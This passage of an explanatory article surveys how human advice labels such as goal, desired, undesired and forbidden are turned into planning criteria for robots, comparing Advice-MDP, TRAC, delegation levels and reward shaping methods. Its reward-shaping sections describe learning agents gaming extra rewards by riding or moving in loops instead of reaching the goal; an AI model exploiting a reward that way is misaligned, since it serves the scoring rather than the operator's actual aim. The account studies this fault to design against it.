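# Steering autonomous agents with human advice: how labels such as goal, desired, undesired and forbidden become planning criteria

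## What it means to advise a planning agent

An autonomous agent, such as a mobile robot, chooses its actions by planning. It searches for a course of action that scores well in a model of its surroundings. A person can steer the agent without controlling its every move, by marking places or actions as ones to reach, prefer, avoid or rule out. These marks are most useful where the model lacks information. *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising* (Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2019) describes a robot that comes to a puddle in a chemical plant. The robot has only cameras, and the images may not show whether the liquid is water or a chemical that would destroy the robot, how deep it is, or how long the robot would last in it. Someone who works at the plant may well know. If that person marks the puddle on the robot's map, the planner can find a way round it without an engineer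 having to add chemistry to the model.

The operator is the person who supervises the agent, whether a trained controller or an ordinary user. Advice is information from the operator about which states or actions to seek or avoid, which the agent uses when choosing its own actions. A label is one piece of advice attached to one state or action, and the four most important labels are goal, desired, undesired and forbidden. A label does not include the reason for it, so the operator would use the same forbidden label for acid, deep water or a spot where an enemy could see the robot. This makes labels quick to give, but the planner cannot extend the advice to a second puddle of acid further down the corridor, so the operator has to mark that puddle too.

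### States, rewards and the value of a route

A label is an addition to a model, usually a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model for planning when actions can go wrong. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) explain the parts of an MDP with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee.

A state is a description of the system at one moment. If the description holds only the robot's location (five places) and whether mail is waiting, there are ten states. Including whether the robot is carrying mail raises the count to twenty. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the count, so anyone who builds such a model leaves out most facts, probably including the chemistry of puddles.

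An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving to the next room. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The office robot's moves might work 90% of the time and leave it where it was the other 10%. These chances depend only on the present state and the action, not on earlier events, which is why the process is called "Markov". The reward R(s) is a number assigned to state s, and it can be negative.

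A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. It differs from a list of moves in that it still applies after a move fails. The horizon is the number of actions over which the planner adds up rewards, and the value of a policy from a given state is the total reward it can expect within that horizon. Vanhée and colleagues write the value with k actions left as

V₀(s) = R(s)

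Vₖ(s) = R(s) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next. So the value of a state is its own reward plus the average value of what follows.

Take a corridor of three cells: Start, Middle and Goal. Start and Middle have a reward of −1 each, which stands for time spent, and Goal has 10. The policy is to move forward, each move works with probability 0.9, and the horizon is two actions. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

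- With no actions left, each cell is worth its own reward: −1, −1 and 10.
- With one action left, Middle is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 7.9, and Start is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) = −2.
- With two actions left, Start is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7.9 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.91.

Counting cases gives the same figure. Both moves succeed with probability 0.81, and the robot then collects a total of 8. In every other case it collects −3. A horizon of three would allow one failed move and raise the value of Start to about 7.5, if the mission ends at the goal and the robot receives the goal reward only once.

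If the puddle is in Middle and the liquid disables the robot as soon as it drives in, the true probability of getting from Middle to Goal is zero, and every run of two actions ends with −3. The planner still calculates 5.91 because its transition probabilities are wrong. An operator could in principle correct them, but would have to estimate how likely the robot is to survive an unknown depth of an unknown liquid. Adding a label requires no such estimate. The Advice-MDP, the model that Vanhée and colleagues propose, keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP and replaces the rewards with labels.

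### Four ways to bring in a person

Advising is one of several ways to use a person's knowledge to guide a robot's behavior, and these methods make quite different demands on the person.

Teleoperation is driving by remote control. It needs no planning model, and it remains the most flexible arrangement, since a human driver can see that some crates are empty and push through them, while a planner's map shows only an obstacle. But the operator has to be present and attentive for the whole mission, ready to give each command when the robot needs it, and any delay slows the robot down.

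Under plan approval, the system proposes a complete plan and the operator accepts or rejects it, usually with a reason, after which the system plans again. MAPGEN, which plans the activities of Mars rovers, works this way. The operator no longer drives but has to judge whole plans, and can do so only between setting a goal and the start of the mission. Every new plan needs a new check, so the operator's work grows with use. In the version that Vanhée and colleagues built for comparison, the operator points to where a proposed route goes wrong, and the system removes that one state and replans. A puddle that spans a dozen cells can therefore take several rejections, as each new route crosses a different part of it, whereas a single drawn shape would have covered all of it.

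A person who writes a reward function does all the work at the beginning, by assigning a number to every state. These numbers are hard to get right. In one example from Boutilier and colleagues, the mail robot receives a reward of 10 in each state where no mail is waiting or in its hands. A short run in which mail arrives and the robot delivers it has a total reward of 20. Subtracting 1 for every action except standing still lowers the total to 16, and also discounting later rewards by a tenth per step lowers it to 12.2. All of these are reasonable ways to score the job, and whoever picks one has to foresee what behaviour it will encourage. A rule that mail must not sit for more than ten minutes cannot be written as a reward on the existing states, because no state records how long the mail has been there. The designer has to add a clock to the state, which multiplies the number of states.

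Advising requires less of the operator than any of these in one respect, because the operator only needs to know something about a place and pick a label for it, without setting a penalty, estimating a probability or steering the robot. The operator can add the label before there is any goal, and it stays on the map for later missions. But the operator's knowledge must be correct, and the operator has to keep some watch for changes. Vanhée and colleagues acknowledge that operators make mistakes and that surroundings change, as when part of a building catches fire. An outdated label can lead a robot into trouble just as a missing one can.

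Even with labels, someone has to decide how many undesired cells are worth crossing to reach a desired one, or whether any number is. The person who writes a reward function decides this openly by choosing the numbers. When the operator gives labels instead, the planner's designer has mostly decided it beforehand, and the operator may not know how.

A system can combine these arrangements. Vanhée and colleagues built a robot that plans a route from labels and then displays it for approval, though the operator can switch off the approval step when time is short. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, "advice" can also mean a person's comments on the agent's actions during training. That kind of advice requires a person's attention throughout training, whereas a planner that uses labels on a map needs no training phase.

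### Three routes to one goal

A small example shows how different planners use the same labels. A robot stands at the entrance to three corridors that lead to the same goal. The corridors do not join on the way, so the robot's first move commits it to one of them. Every move succeeds, and the mission ends when the robot reaches the goal.

| Route | Moves to the goal | Labelled cells on the way | Unlabelled cells on the way |
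|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 forbidden | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 undesired | 2 |
| C | 10 | 2 desired | 7 |

Corridor A might contain the unidentified puddle, corridor B a stretch of loose sand, and corridor C some firm ground that the operator knows is safe. The cell counts exclude the starting cell and the goal.

Without the labels, every cell before the goal, including the starting cell, has a reward of −1 and the goal has a reward of 10, as in the corridor above. Route A is worth 10 − 4 = 6, route B 4 and route C 0. The planner takes route A, which goes through the puddle, because it has the highest value.

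The labels make A look bad, but it is much less clear which corridor should replace it. On labels alone, C is clearly the best, because it is the only corridor with something to seek and nothing to avoid. But it is also two and a half times as long as A and four moves longer than B, and the operator never said whether staying off the sand is worth four extra moves. A planner that treats "forbidden" as a large penalty could still choose A if the alternatives were bad enough. The choice also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. With a horizon of eight actions, it stops two moves short of the goal in corridor C, so it gives that route no credit for reaching the goal.

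### Programs that take advice

The idea of telling a program things instead of rewriting it goes back to the 1950s. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), a paper he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, written before the program existed, describes it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence gives an order ("turn left"), while a declarative sentence states something ("the liquid is acid") and leaves the program to work out what follows for its actions. Labels on a map fall somewhere between the two. Like a declarative sentence, a label describes a place and leaves the agent to choose its moves, but it expresses the operator's wish about the place rather than a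 fact about it.

Karen Myers of SRI International brought advice to automated planning in the 1990s. Planners of the time took in a description and a set of goals and returned a finished plan, and the user could not intervene in between. *Advisable Planning Systems* (Myers 1996) proposed letting users give advice to make planners easier to use. *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (Myers 1996) provided a formal language for advice and an algorithm for finding plans that satisfy it. Her hierarchical planner broke large tasks into smaller ones until it reached steps it could carry out. *Domain Metatheories* (Myers 2000) illustrates the language with travel. A user can specify which things to use in a given role (three-star hotels with private bathrooms while in Scotland) or which methods to use for a kind of task (no flights between cities less than 200 miles apart). With each piece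 of advice, the user tells the planner either to use something or not to use it.

This advice vocabulary, the set of statements an interface lets the operator make, is much richer than four labels on a map. One sentence about short flights covers every pair of cities. But before anyone can give such advice, somebody must describe the planner's methods and objects in terms that users care about, such as comfort or means of transport. Myers's basic algorithm treated all advice as binding, so if no plan could satisfy every piece of it, the user got no plan. Myers later developed ways to relax the advice in such cases.

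The labels come largely from a group at the University of Caen in Normandy. *Integrating the Human Recommendations in the Decision Process of Autonomous Agents* (Côté, Bouzid and Mouaddib, 2011) presented the Goal Biased MDP, in which a person recommends "desirable" states or warns against "undesirable" ones. The agent then updates its policy only in the states the recommendation concerns. *Integrating Human Recommendations in the Decision Process of Autonomous Agents* (2013), by the same three researchers, presented a second model, which translates a recommendation into a partial policy. They place it midway between an autonomous agent and a teleoperated one. The Advice-MDP, which Mouaddib and two other researchers introduced in 2019, has both of the 2011 labels and adds goals, forbidden states and actions forbidden only in certain states.

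## What each label asks the agent to do

The 2011 and 2019 Caen models both use the words "desirable" and "undesirable", but they differ in whether these words express hard or soft advice. Hard advice excludes every policy that violates it. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), a paper on explaining to users why a planning problem has no solution, such advice divides all valid plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and there may be no acceptable ones. Soft advice makes some plans better than others without ruling any out, so other considerations can outweigh it. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cooking for someone with a gluten sensitivity, where avoiding gluten is a hard rule and the shape of the pasta is a preference. In its planning tool, users decide whether each instruction is hard or soft. Earlier work had found that hard rules alone were too rigid,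 and that numeric weights confused users, who did not know which number to pick.

The designer of the 2019 robot has already fixed how binding each type of advice is, so the operator only clicks on a type and draws on the map.

### Goals and desired states

A goal is a state the agent has to reach. The Advice-MDP measures compliance by the expected number of visits to goal states. The robot that Vanhée and colleagues built looks for the shortest trajectory that reaches all the goals on the map, so if there are two goals, it tries to visit both. However, a goal is not hard advice, because the model gives a policy that misses a goal a lower score instead of excluding it. If a locked door cuts off the goal, the planner still produces a policy, and that policy does not indicate that the mission has failed.

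A desired state is one the operator would like the agent to pass through. The 2019 robot's map shows these areas in green. They might be safe ground or ground hidden from an opponent, which the robot should try to cross while still moving generally towards its goal. This advice is soft, so a route through two desired cells complies better than a route through one, and an agent that cannot reach any takes a route without them.

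Côté and colleagues treat a desirable state more like a stopover. They call it a "weak constraint", which the agent may fail to follow, but they also write that the agent should reach it before its goal. In their example, a vacuum cleaner must go to a dirty patch of floor, and if no path leads there, it asks the operator to drive. That is a stronger response than the term "weak constraint" suggests. One visit is enough for a dirty floor, whereas on ground that hides the robot every extra cell helps, and the label "desired" alone does not distinguish the two cases.

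### Undesired and forbidden states

In the 2011 model, "undesirable" is the strongest label an operator can give a state. It is a strong constraint, meaning the agent should never enter that state. The vacuum cleaner's operator would use this label for stairs. Côté and colleagues also call these states "forbidden", so the two words meant the same thing at that point. Because moves can go wrong, the agent may still end up in such a state, and it then asks the operator to take over.

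In the 2019 model, the robot should avoid undesired states, marked in orange on the map, if possible, but may cross them to reach the goal or many more desired areas. Vanhée and colleagues' examples include unsteady ground, areas with people who are not hostile, and acid that acts so slowly that it would destroy the robot only after the mission.

Red areas are forbidden. Examples are slippery ground that might cause a crash, places where someone might spot the robot, and the unidentified puddle. But the robot should avoid these areas only as long as it has another way to reach the goal. If the puddle lies across the only corridor, the robot drives into it, even though an operator who marked it as forbidden may well expect the robot to stop in front of it.

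The formal definition leaves this point more open than the description of the colours does. It gives goals and forbidden states equal importance and accepts any policy on the Pareto front, meaning any policy that no other policy beats on one count without doing worse on the other. If the only way to the goal leads through a forbidden cell, staying put and driving through are both on the front, because each satisfies one criterion and fails the other. The choice between them depends on the algorithm that solves the model, and on the operator if the approval step is on.

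Forbidden states therefore fit neither definition exactly. Under the 2019 ranking, a goal can outweigh them, but no number of desired or undesired cells can. This table compares the two models and lists the agent's fallback after each rule.

| Label | Côté and colleagues, 2011 | Vanhée and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach it | Reach it; same rank as forbidden states. If unreachable, the planner still returns a policy |
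| Desired state | Weak: visit it before the goal. If no path exists, ask the operator to drive | Soft: cross it while heading for the goal. If out of reach, go without |
| Undesired state | Strong: never enter. After entering by accident, ask the operator to drive | Soft: avoid if possible. Otherwise cross it |
| Forbidden state | Not a separate label | Avoid unless there is no other way to the goal. Then cross it |
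| Forbidden action | None | Hard: never choose it. If every action in a state is forbidden, no policy complies |

The two models can lead the robot to act differently in the three corridors, where A has a forbidden cell, B has undesired cells and C has desired ones. Under either model, the robot should take C. If a collapsed ceiling closes C, the robot takes B under the 2019 model, crossing the loose sand. Under the 2011 model, it has no acceptable route left, because that model has only one negative label and so rules out both A and B. If B closes as well, the robot following the 2019 model goes through the forbidden cell in A.

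### Forbidden and preferred actions

In the Advice-MDP, the only advice that is always a hard constraint is a ban on an action in particular states. For instance, an operator can forbid switching on a visible sensor where an enemy might notice it. The planner removes the banned action from those states before it compares anything else, so no goal can override the ban, however important.

It makes sense to apply strict bans to actions rather than places, because an agent chooses its actions but does not fully control where it ends up. It can always obey a ban on actions as long as one permitted action remains, whereas a robot on ice can steer away from a forbidden cell and still slide into it. But banning a single action may not keep the robot out of a place. If "move east" is forbidden in the cell west of the puddle, the robot can still enter from the north, so the operator would have to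 ban every move that might lead in.

The Advice-MDP has no label for preferred actions. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, studied them in simulated soccer, where two attackers learned by trial and error to score against a goalkeeper. In an earlier version of their method, a person could advise that the value of shooting should be at least 1 when the distance to the goal was at most 15 metres and the angle between the goalkeeper and the centre of the goal was at least 25 degrees. Most people don't know what number to give for the reward an action will bring. The new version let a person advise the learner to prefer shooting to passing in the same situation, without giving a value for either. The learner then tries to make its estimate of the value of shooting exceed its estimate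 for passing by some margin.

This advice is soft, meaning the learner can fall short of the margin at a penalty, in case its experience indicates that the advice is imperfect. The learner can depart from the advice without notifying anyone, which is reasonable in a soccer simulation but unsuitable for a ban on entering acid.

Comparative advice doesn't require the person to give a number, but it needs a second action to compare with. To recommend shooting, Maclin and colleagues had to state that it was better than each of the other five actions. Absolute advice against an action still needed a number, so the researchers expressed "do not move away from the goal" as a value below a constant, for which they used the average value in the training data. The Caen labels are absolute in form, since the operator marks a cell as undesired without naming an alternative. In the 2019 model, however,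 an undesired label has an effect only through comparison with other routes.

### How long a label lasts and how much it dictates

A goal normally belongs to one mission, while a label for stairs can stay on the map for years. It is harder to tell how long a danger label will stay valid, because the danger may depend on the mission. The slow acid is merely undesired if nobody needs the robot afterwards, but Vanhée and colleagues note that it may have to become forbidden if losing the robot would interfere with later work. The old label would then be wrong, even though neither the acid nor the operator's knowledge of it had changed. An operator who reuses a map has to remember which assumptions about the mission each label depends on.

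Advice also differs in how much of the agent's behaviour it dictates. *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (2021), a study in which people improved plans for drones, separates control advice from declarative advice. Control advice gives explicit commands, such as to fly a certain drone to a location, take a photo and then go on to another site. Declarative advice specifies a property of the plan, such as that the drone could photograph a particular target, and leaves the steps to the planner. All four state labels are declarative. A forbidden action is closer to a command, although it rules out one move without choosing another.

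A command is easier to check than a declarative label, because the drone either flew to the location or did not. But a command holds the agent to a method that may stop making sense when conditions change. With a declarative label, the planner can look for another method, though the operator may not expect the one it finds.

### Permission and preference in TRAC

Four labels leave out some things that supervisors commonly say to the people who work for them, "ask me first" among them. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, describe a wider vocabulary called TRAC, short for Taskable Reactive Agent Communities. Their test system directed simulated trucks and helicopters that gathered information after a hurricane in Central America. TRAC has these types of guidance:

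- A permission requirement makes the agent obtain approval before certain actions, such as abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3.
- A consultation requirement passes a class of decisions to the supervisor, such as where to put staging bases.
- A strategy preference recommends how to do a task, for instance using helicopters for surveys only where trucks will not get through for more than a week.
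- A community-level constraint applies to the agents as a group, as in keeping two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters.

The supervisor can also set how often agents report and in how much detail. Myers and Morley had not yet built the community-level constraints into the test system.

A permission requirement is a hard constraint until the supervisor lifts it. If the supervisor refuses, the agent tries its next-best plans in order until it finds a permissible one or runs out. Requiring permission seems to suit an unidentified puddle better than either reading of "forbidden". The robot would not drive in without approval, and it would not give up a route that someone on the spot could approve in seconds, though it would need a supervisor who answers.

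Strategy preferences are soft, even when their wording ("only use helicopters") sounds strict. In the test system, such a preference is expressed as a rule with a context in which it applies and a response that the agent should or should not choose. One rule recommends responding to a medical emergency that involves more than ten people and is more severe than the agent's current task is important. The agent may still lack the resources to respond. Including a context also partly solves the problem of outdated labels, because a rule stops applying when its condition no longer holds, provided the supervisor stated that condition.

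Myers and Morley resolve direct conflicts between rules ("do P" against "don't do P") by giving the rules an order of priority. Their system does not detect conflicts that appear only later, when two rules that seem compatible lead to a deadlock. Côté and colleagues acknowledge a simpler version of the same problem, in which two recommendations that send the agent along opposite paths can produce a bad policy.

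Myers and Morley also assume that TRAC's agents can already do their tasks unaided, so guidance adapts their behaviour to the supervisor's preferences. This assumption does not hold in the Caen models, where a label on a puddle gives the robot knowledge it lacks. Treating all guidance as preference is therefore safer in TRAC's setting than it would be in a chemical plant.

### Delegation by goals, plans and constraints

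Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, start from how people delegate to each other. They argue that supervisor and subordinate need a shared model of the tasks, arranged from broad to detailed, so that the supervisor can give instructions at any level. They compare this to a sports team's playbook, in which a short name stands for a whole pattern of play. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five ways of delegating with such a model and what each obliges the subordinate to do. The last column adds the nearest Caen label.

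| The supervisor gives | The subordinate's duty | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot | Goal |
| A plan | Follow it regardless of outcome, or report that it cannot | None |
| States or actions to avoid | Avoid them if possible, and report if not | Undesired, forbidden |
| States or actions to achieve on the way | Achieve them if possible, and report if not | Desired |
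| A policy, meaning a statement of what is worth how much | Get as much value as possible | None; the designer sets the ranking |

A subordinate given a goal may drop any method that fails, while one given a plan carries on with the method even if the result is useless. The list has only one kind of avoidance, while the 2019 model has two, so any difference in seriousness has to be set in the policy. In one system, a commander could give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 when they came from a reconnaissance task and went from a certain satellite to a certain division. A policy of this kind would let the operator state how bad sand is compared with a detour, but it would also bring back the numbers that labels were meant to avoid.

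The duty to report is the most useful addition. An attentive operator of the 2019 robot can spot a route through a red area at the approval step, but not when that step is off. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, argues that a subordinate whose plan is likely to destroy it should normally check with the supervisor, even if the instructions permit the plan. People do this without being told because they share unstated rules, whereas a machine has only the rules that someone has built in.

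A supervisor can choose how much checking to require separately from choosing the label. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, sets out levels of authority. With full authority, the subordinate need not even report. At lower levels it must inform the supervisor and allow an override, or wait for approval, and some levels give it less authority still. A supervisor could give full authority for the flight to a target but require approval for take-off. On a map, the supervisor could let the agent move freely through orange areas but require approval for red ones.

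These proposals went well beyond what the working systems could do. The playbook prototypes that Miller describes accepted plans and intermediate states to achieve, and a separate system handled policies. The prototypes did not yet accept instructions about what to avoid, which account for two of the four main labels, but Miller thought the playbook could be extended to support them.

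## Turning labels into one reward

The simplest way to use labels in an ordinary planner is to turn each one into a number and add it to the reward. A route's total reward is then a weighted sum of the number of moves and the number of labelled cells of each type along the route. Any standard algorithm for MDPs can find the best policy, since it treats a penalty for acid the same as a penalty for using fuel. The designer usually chooses the weights, and may never have seen the building.

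### What the weights decide

Suppose the designer of the robot in the three corridors sets the goal at +20 and each move at −1. Entering a labelled cell adds −10 if the cell is forbidden, −1 if it is undesired and +1 if it is desired. The routes then score as follows:

- A: 20 − 4 − 10 = 6
- B: 20 − 6 − 3 = 11
- C: 20 − 10 + 2 = 12

The robot takes corridor C, as the labels suggest it should. But C wins by only one point, and its score depends on its length, which is unrelated to the labels. If crates in C add four moves to the route, its score drops to 8 and the robot crosses the loose sand in B. If B is closed and C takes 20 moves, C scores 2 and the robot drives through the forbidden cell in A.

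| Situation | A | B | C | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 6 | 11 | 12 | C |
| C grows to 14 moves | 6 | 11 | 8 | B |
| B is closed, C takes 20 moves | 6 | – | 2 | A |

The operator changed no labels; the weights fixed the trade-offs from the start. One forbidden cell lowers the reward as much as ten extra moves, and replacing B's three undesired cells with C's two desired ones offsets five extra moves. C therefore scores higher than B if it takes at most 10 moves, and higher than A if it takes at most 15. An operator who saw these figures might well object to them, but the map shows only colours. The same weights also make ten cells of loose sand exactly as bad as one cell of acid, which few people would mean by "undesired" and "forbidden".

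One remedy is a much larger penalty. At −100 for the forbidden cell, A scores −84, and the robot would choose A only if C took more than 106 moves. If the designer knows the length of the longest route on the map, they can always set a penalty large enough to keep the robot out of the puddle as long as another route exists.

The size of the penalty also has other effects. When moves can go wrong, the planner multiplies the penalty by the chance of an accident, so at −100 a 5% chance of sliding into the forbidden cell counts as much as five extra moves. At −1,000 it counts as much as fifty, and the robot may take very long detours to avoid driving past a red area. The penalty also determines what the robot does when A is the only corridor left. At −10 it drives through the puddle, but at −100 it stands still unless the planner looks more than 84 moves ahead, because waiting subtracts only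 1 per move. Whether a robot stops at acid or enters it therefore depends on a number that the designer chose for a different reason.

A planner can avoid these exchange rates by not adding the counts together. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) describes the reward in multi-objective reinforcement learning as a vector with one component per objective. The Advice-MDP also keeps its counts separate, and it ranks them.

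### Rewards that pay for going in circles

Positive weights cause a different fault, because a robot can visit the same place more than once. Suppose the two desired cells in corridor C are next to each other, and the designer raises their weight to +2 to give the label more influence. Each move between them now adds 2 for the label and subtracts 1 for the move, so the robot gains 1 every time, whereas it receives the goal's reward of 20 only once. A planner with a fixed horizon sends the robot back and forth until it has just enough moves left to reach the goal, and a planner with no horizon never sends it there. The original weight of +1 only just avoids this, since the label's reward cancels the penalty for moving and the robot can delay without reducing its total reward.

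Many planners discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. With γ below 1, the loop has a finite total, but the robot may still stay in it instead of going to the goal. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth 100, five times the goal reward. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 10, and the robot's choice depends on how far away the goal is. The robot leaves if the goal is four moves beyond the desired cells, because going there is worth about 11.1, but stays if the goal is five moves away, because going there is then worth only about 9.0.

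The designer could reward the robot for each desired cell only on the first visit. But then the state would have to record which desired cells the robot has already visited, so ten desired cells would multiply the number of states by 1,024.

The best-known case of this fault comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent learned to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling over will rarely reach the goal by chance, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The agent therefore received extra rewards to guide its learning, a technique called reward shaping. It got these rewards for making progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect them repeatedly. Part of any loop leads away from the goal, so the agent evidently lost less reward on that part than it gained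 while riding towards the goal.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the fault on a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent started in the top left corner and received a reward for reaching the bottom right. It also earned 1 each time it followed the advice to go right or down, which is correct everywhere on this grid. But it could earn 1 every second move by alternating between right and left. Over 100 attempts, the agent that received this reward directly became worse at reaching the goal as it discovered the loop. A planner with a complete model of the grid would have found the loop in its first calculation.

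### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to the form of the extra reward, and identified a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. For a move from s to s′ the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

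Potential works much like height. The agent earns something by climbing and pays it back by coming down, so a round trip brings no profit. For three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in between cancel, so the total after n moves is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the best policy without shaping is still the best with it.

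If both desired cells in corridor C have a potential of 2, every other cell has 0, and there is no discount, the robot earns 2 on entering the pair, nothing for moving between them, and −2 on leaving. Going back and forth now just wastes moves. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that single moves in a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward. These rewards cancel over the whole loop, so no policy can raise its total by looping.

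Missions that end need one more condition, because the last term no longer shrinks to zero. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero in every state where a mission can end. Otherwise, a robot whose mission timed out in a desired cell would keep the reward of 2 it earned on entering, which would encourage plans that let time run out there.

Potentials can also change during learning, for example if an operator adds a label halfway through. Bahrpeyma cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the potentials still cancel if the reward for each move subtracts the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and adds the new state's potential at the time the agent arrived. An agent that learns from stored records of old moves can break this rule if it recalculates only the new state's potential using newer values.

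Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy look best in some MDP. A designer who wants to use one safely therefore has to know more about the task.

But this guarantee is often wrong for labels on a map. Suppose the designer uses the earlier weights as potentials: −10 for the forbidden cell, −1 for undesired cells and +1 for desired ones. The robot loses 10 when it enters the puddle and gets 10 back when it leaves. Without a discount, A scores 16, B 14 and C 10, the same as without labels, so the robot goes through the puddle. The method relies on the original reward being correct and uses advice only to help the agent find a good policy sooner. An operator who marks a puddle wants to change the best policy by adding something the original reward lacks.

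Potentials are therefore useful for agents that learn by trial and error, but of little use to a planner that already computes the best policy exactly. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora on agents that keep a table of estimated values for each action and choose actions by comparing those values. Shaping such an agent with Φ has the same effect as starting its estimates for each state at Φ, so even here a label expressed as a potential only provides a first guess that experience gradually replaces.

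A learning agent also receives a shaping reward only after it has acted. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) makes this objection to reward shaping in general, because the teacher can complain about an undesirable action afterwards but cannot prevent it. A planner with a map can avoid a penalised puddle on its first trip, but an agent that has to discover the penalty must drive into the puddle at least once.

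### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted people to be able to state advice as an ordinary reward, with the agent still learning the best policy for the original task. Potentials make some advice hard to express. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in each. If the action leads from one state to the other, the two potentials cancel and the agent receives no reward for following the advice. The expert can't avoid this without knowing which states lead to which.

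Their method has the agent work out the potential itself. Alongside its estimates for the task, the agent learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), from the advice reward with its sign reversed. Once these values have settled, they satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a)

The left side has the form of a potential-based shaping reward, and the right side is what the expert asked for. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that if Φ started at zero, the agent could choose the action with the highest learned value and still find the best policy for the original task.

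The first results were good. On the 20 by 20 grid, the agent learned much faster with the advice that had trapped the other agent than with no advice. The researchers also tested the method on a cart that has to keep a pole upright, with advice to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Their agent learned to balance the pole reliably after about 30 attempts, and did better than agents with no advice or with the same advice in other forms. Adding the advice reward directly did less harm on this task than on the grid, because the aim is to keep going as long as possible, which a loop can do. For knowledge about places, a fixed potential is simpler. The researchers note that on the grid, a potential that rises to the right and downwards works better at the start, since the agent doesn't have to learn it.

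*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the guarantee was false. The proof had added up the shaping rewards from the agent's first step, when Φ was still zero. From any later step t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential the agent has learned by then. This amount depends on the action, so the action with the highest learned value may not be the best one. There is also a simpler reason to doubt the guarantee. If the shaping reward comes to equal the advice reward on average, the agent is learning from the plain sum of the task and advice rewards, which is what made the bicycle go round in circles.

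The original tests had used only good advice, so they could not reveal the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid, where an "expert" rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration at the start. The researchers then corrected the agent by adding the current Φₜ back in whenever it chose an action, and it found the best policy. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Rewarding every good move makes Φ increasingly negative, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping had added and discourages the moves the expert recommended.

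Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns values Q from the task and, separately, values Φ from the advice with its sign reversed, and chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1, falls by 1/C after each attempt and stops at zero. After that, the agent acts on the task reward alone, so bad advice can delay it but not mislead it permanently. On the small grid, the PIES agent found the best policy despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than the unadvised agent on the large grid and the cart-and-pole task, and slightly faster on the small grid.

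These results depend on C, which sets how long the advice lasts. On the small grid, the researchers knew which advice was good and used C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good, but a real system usually lacks that information. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this criticism, noting that a fixed schedule can waste effort on bad advice and underuse good advice.

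The fading weight is a more basic problem for an operator's labels. If the task reward contains no penalty for the puddle, an agent with C = 100 might stay out of it at first, but after about a hundred missions the label would have no influence and the agent would learn to take corridor A. PIES suits hints that an agent will eventually stop needing, whereas a warning about acid remains useful as long as the acid is there.

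### The Goal Biased MDP

In the first Caen model, from 2011, Côté and colleagues change the transition probabilities for undesired states and the reward for desired ones, without weighting the labels. They then recalculate only part of the policy.

For undesired states, they add a state called w to the model. Once in w, the agent stays there whatever it does and receives a reward of zero. It stands for the robot stopping and asking the operator to drive. If the operator marks a state f as undesired, the planner redirects to w every transition that would have ended in f:

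T̂(s, a, f) = 0

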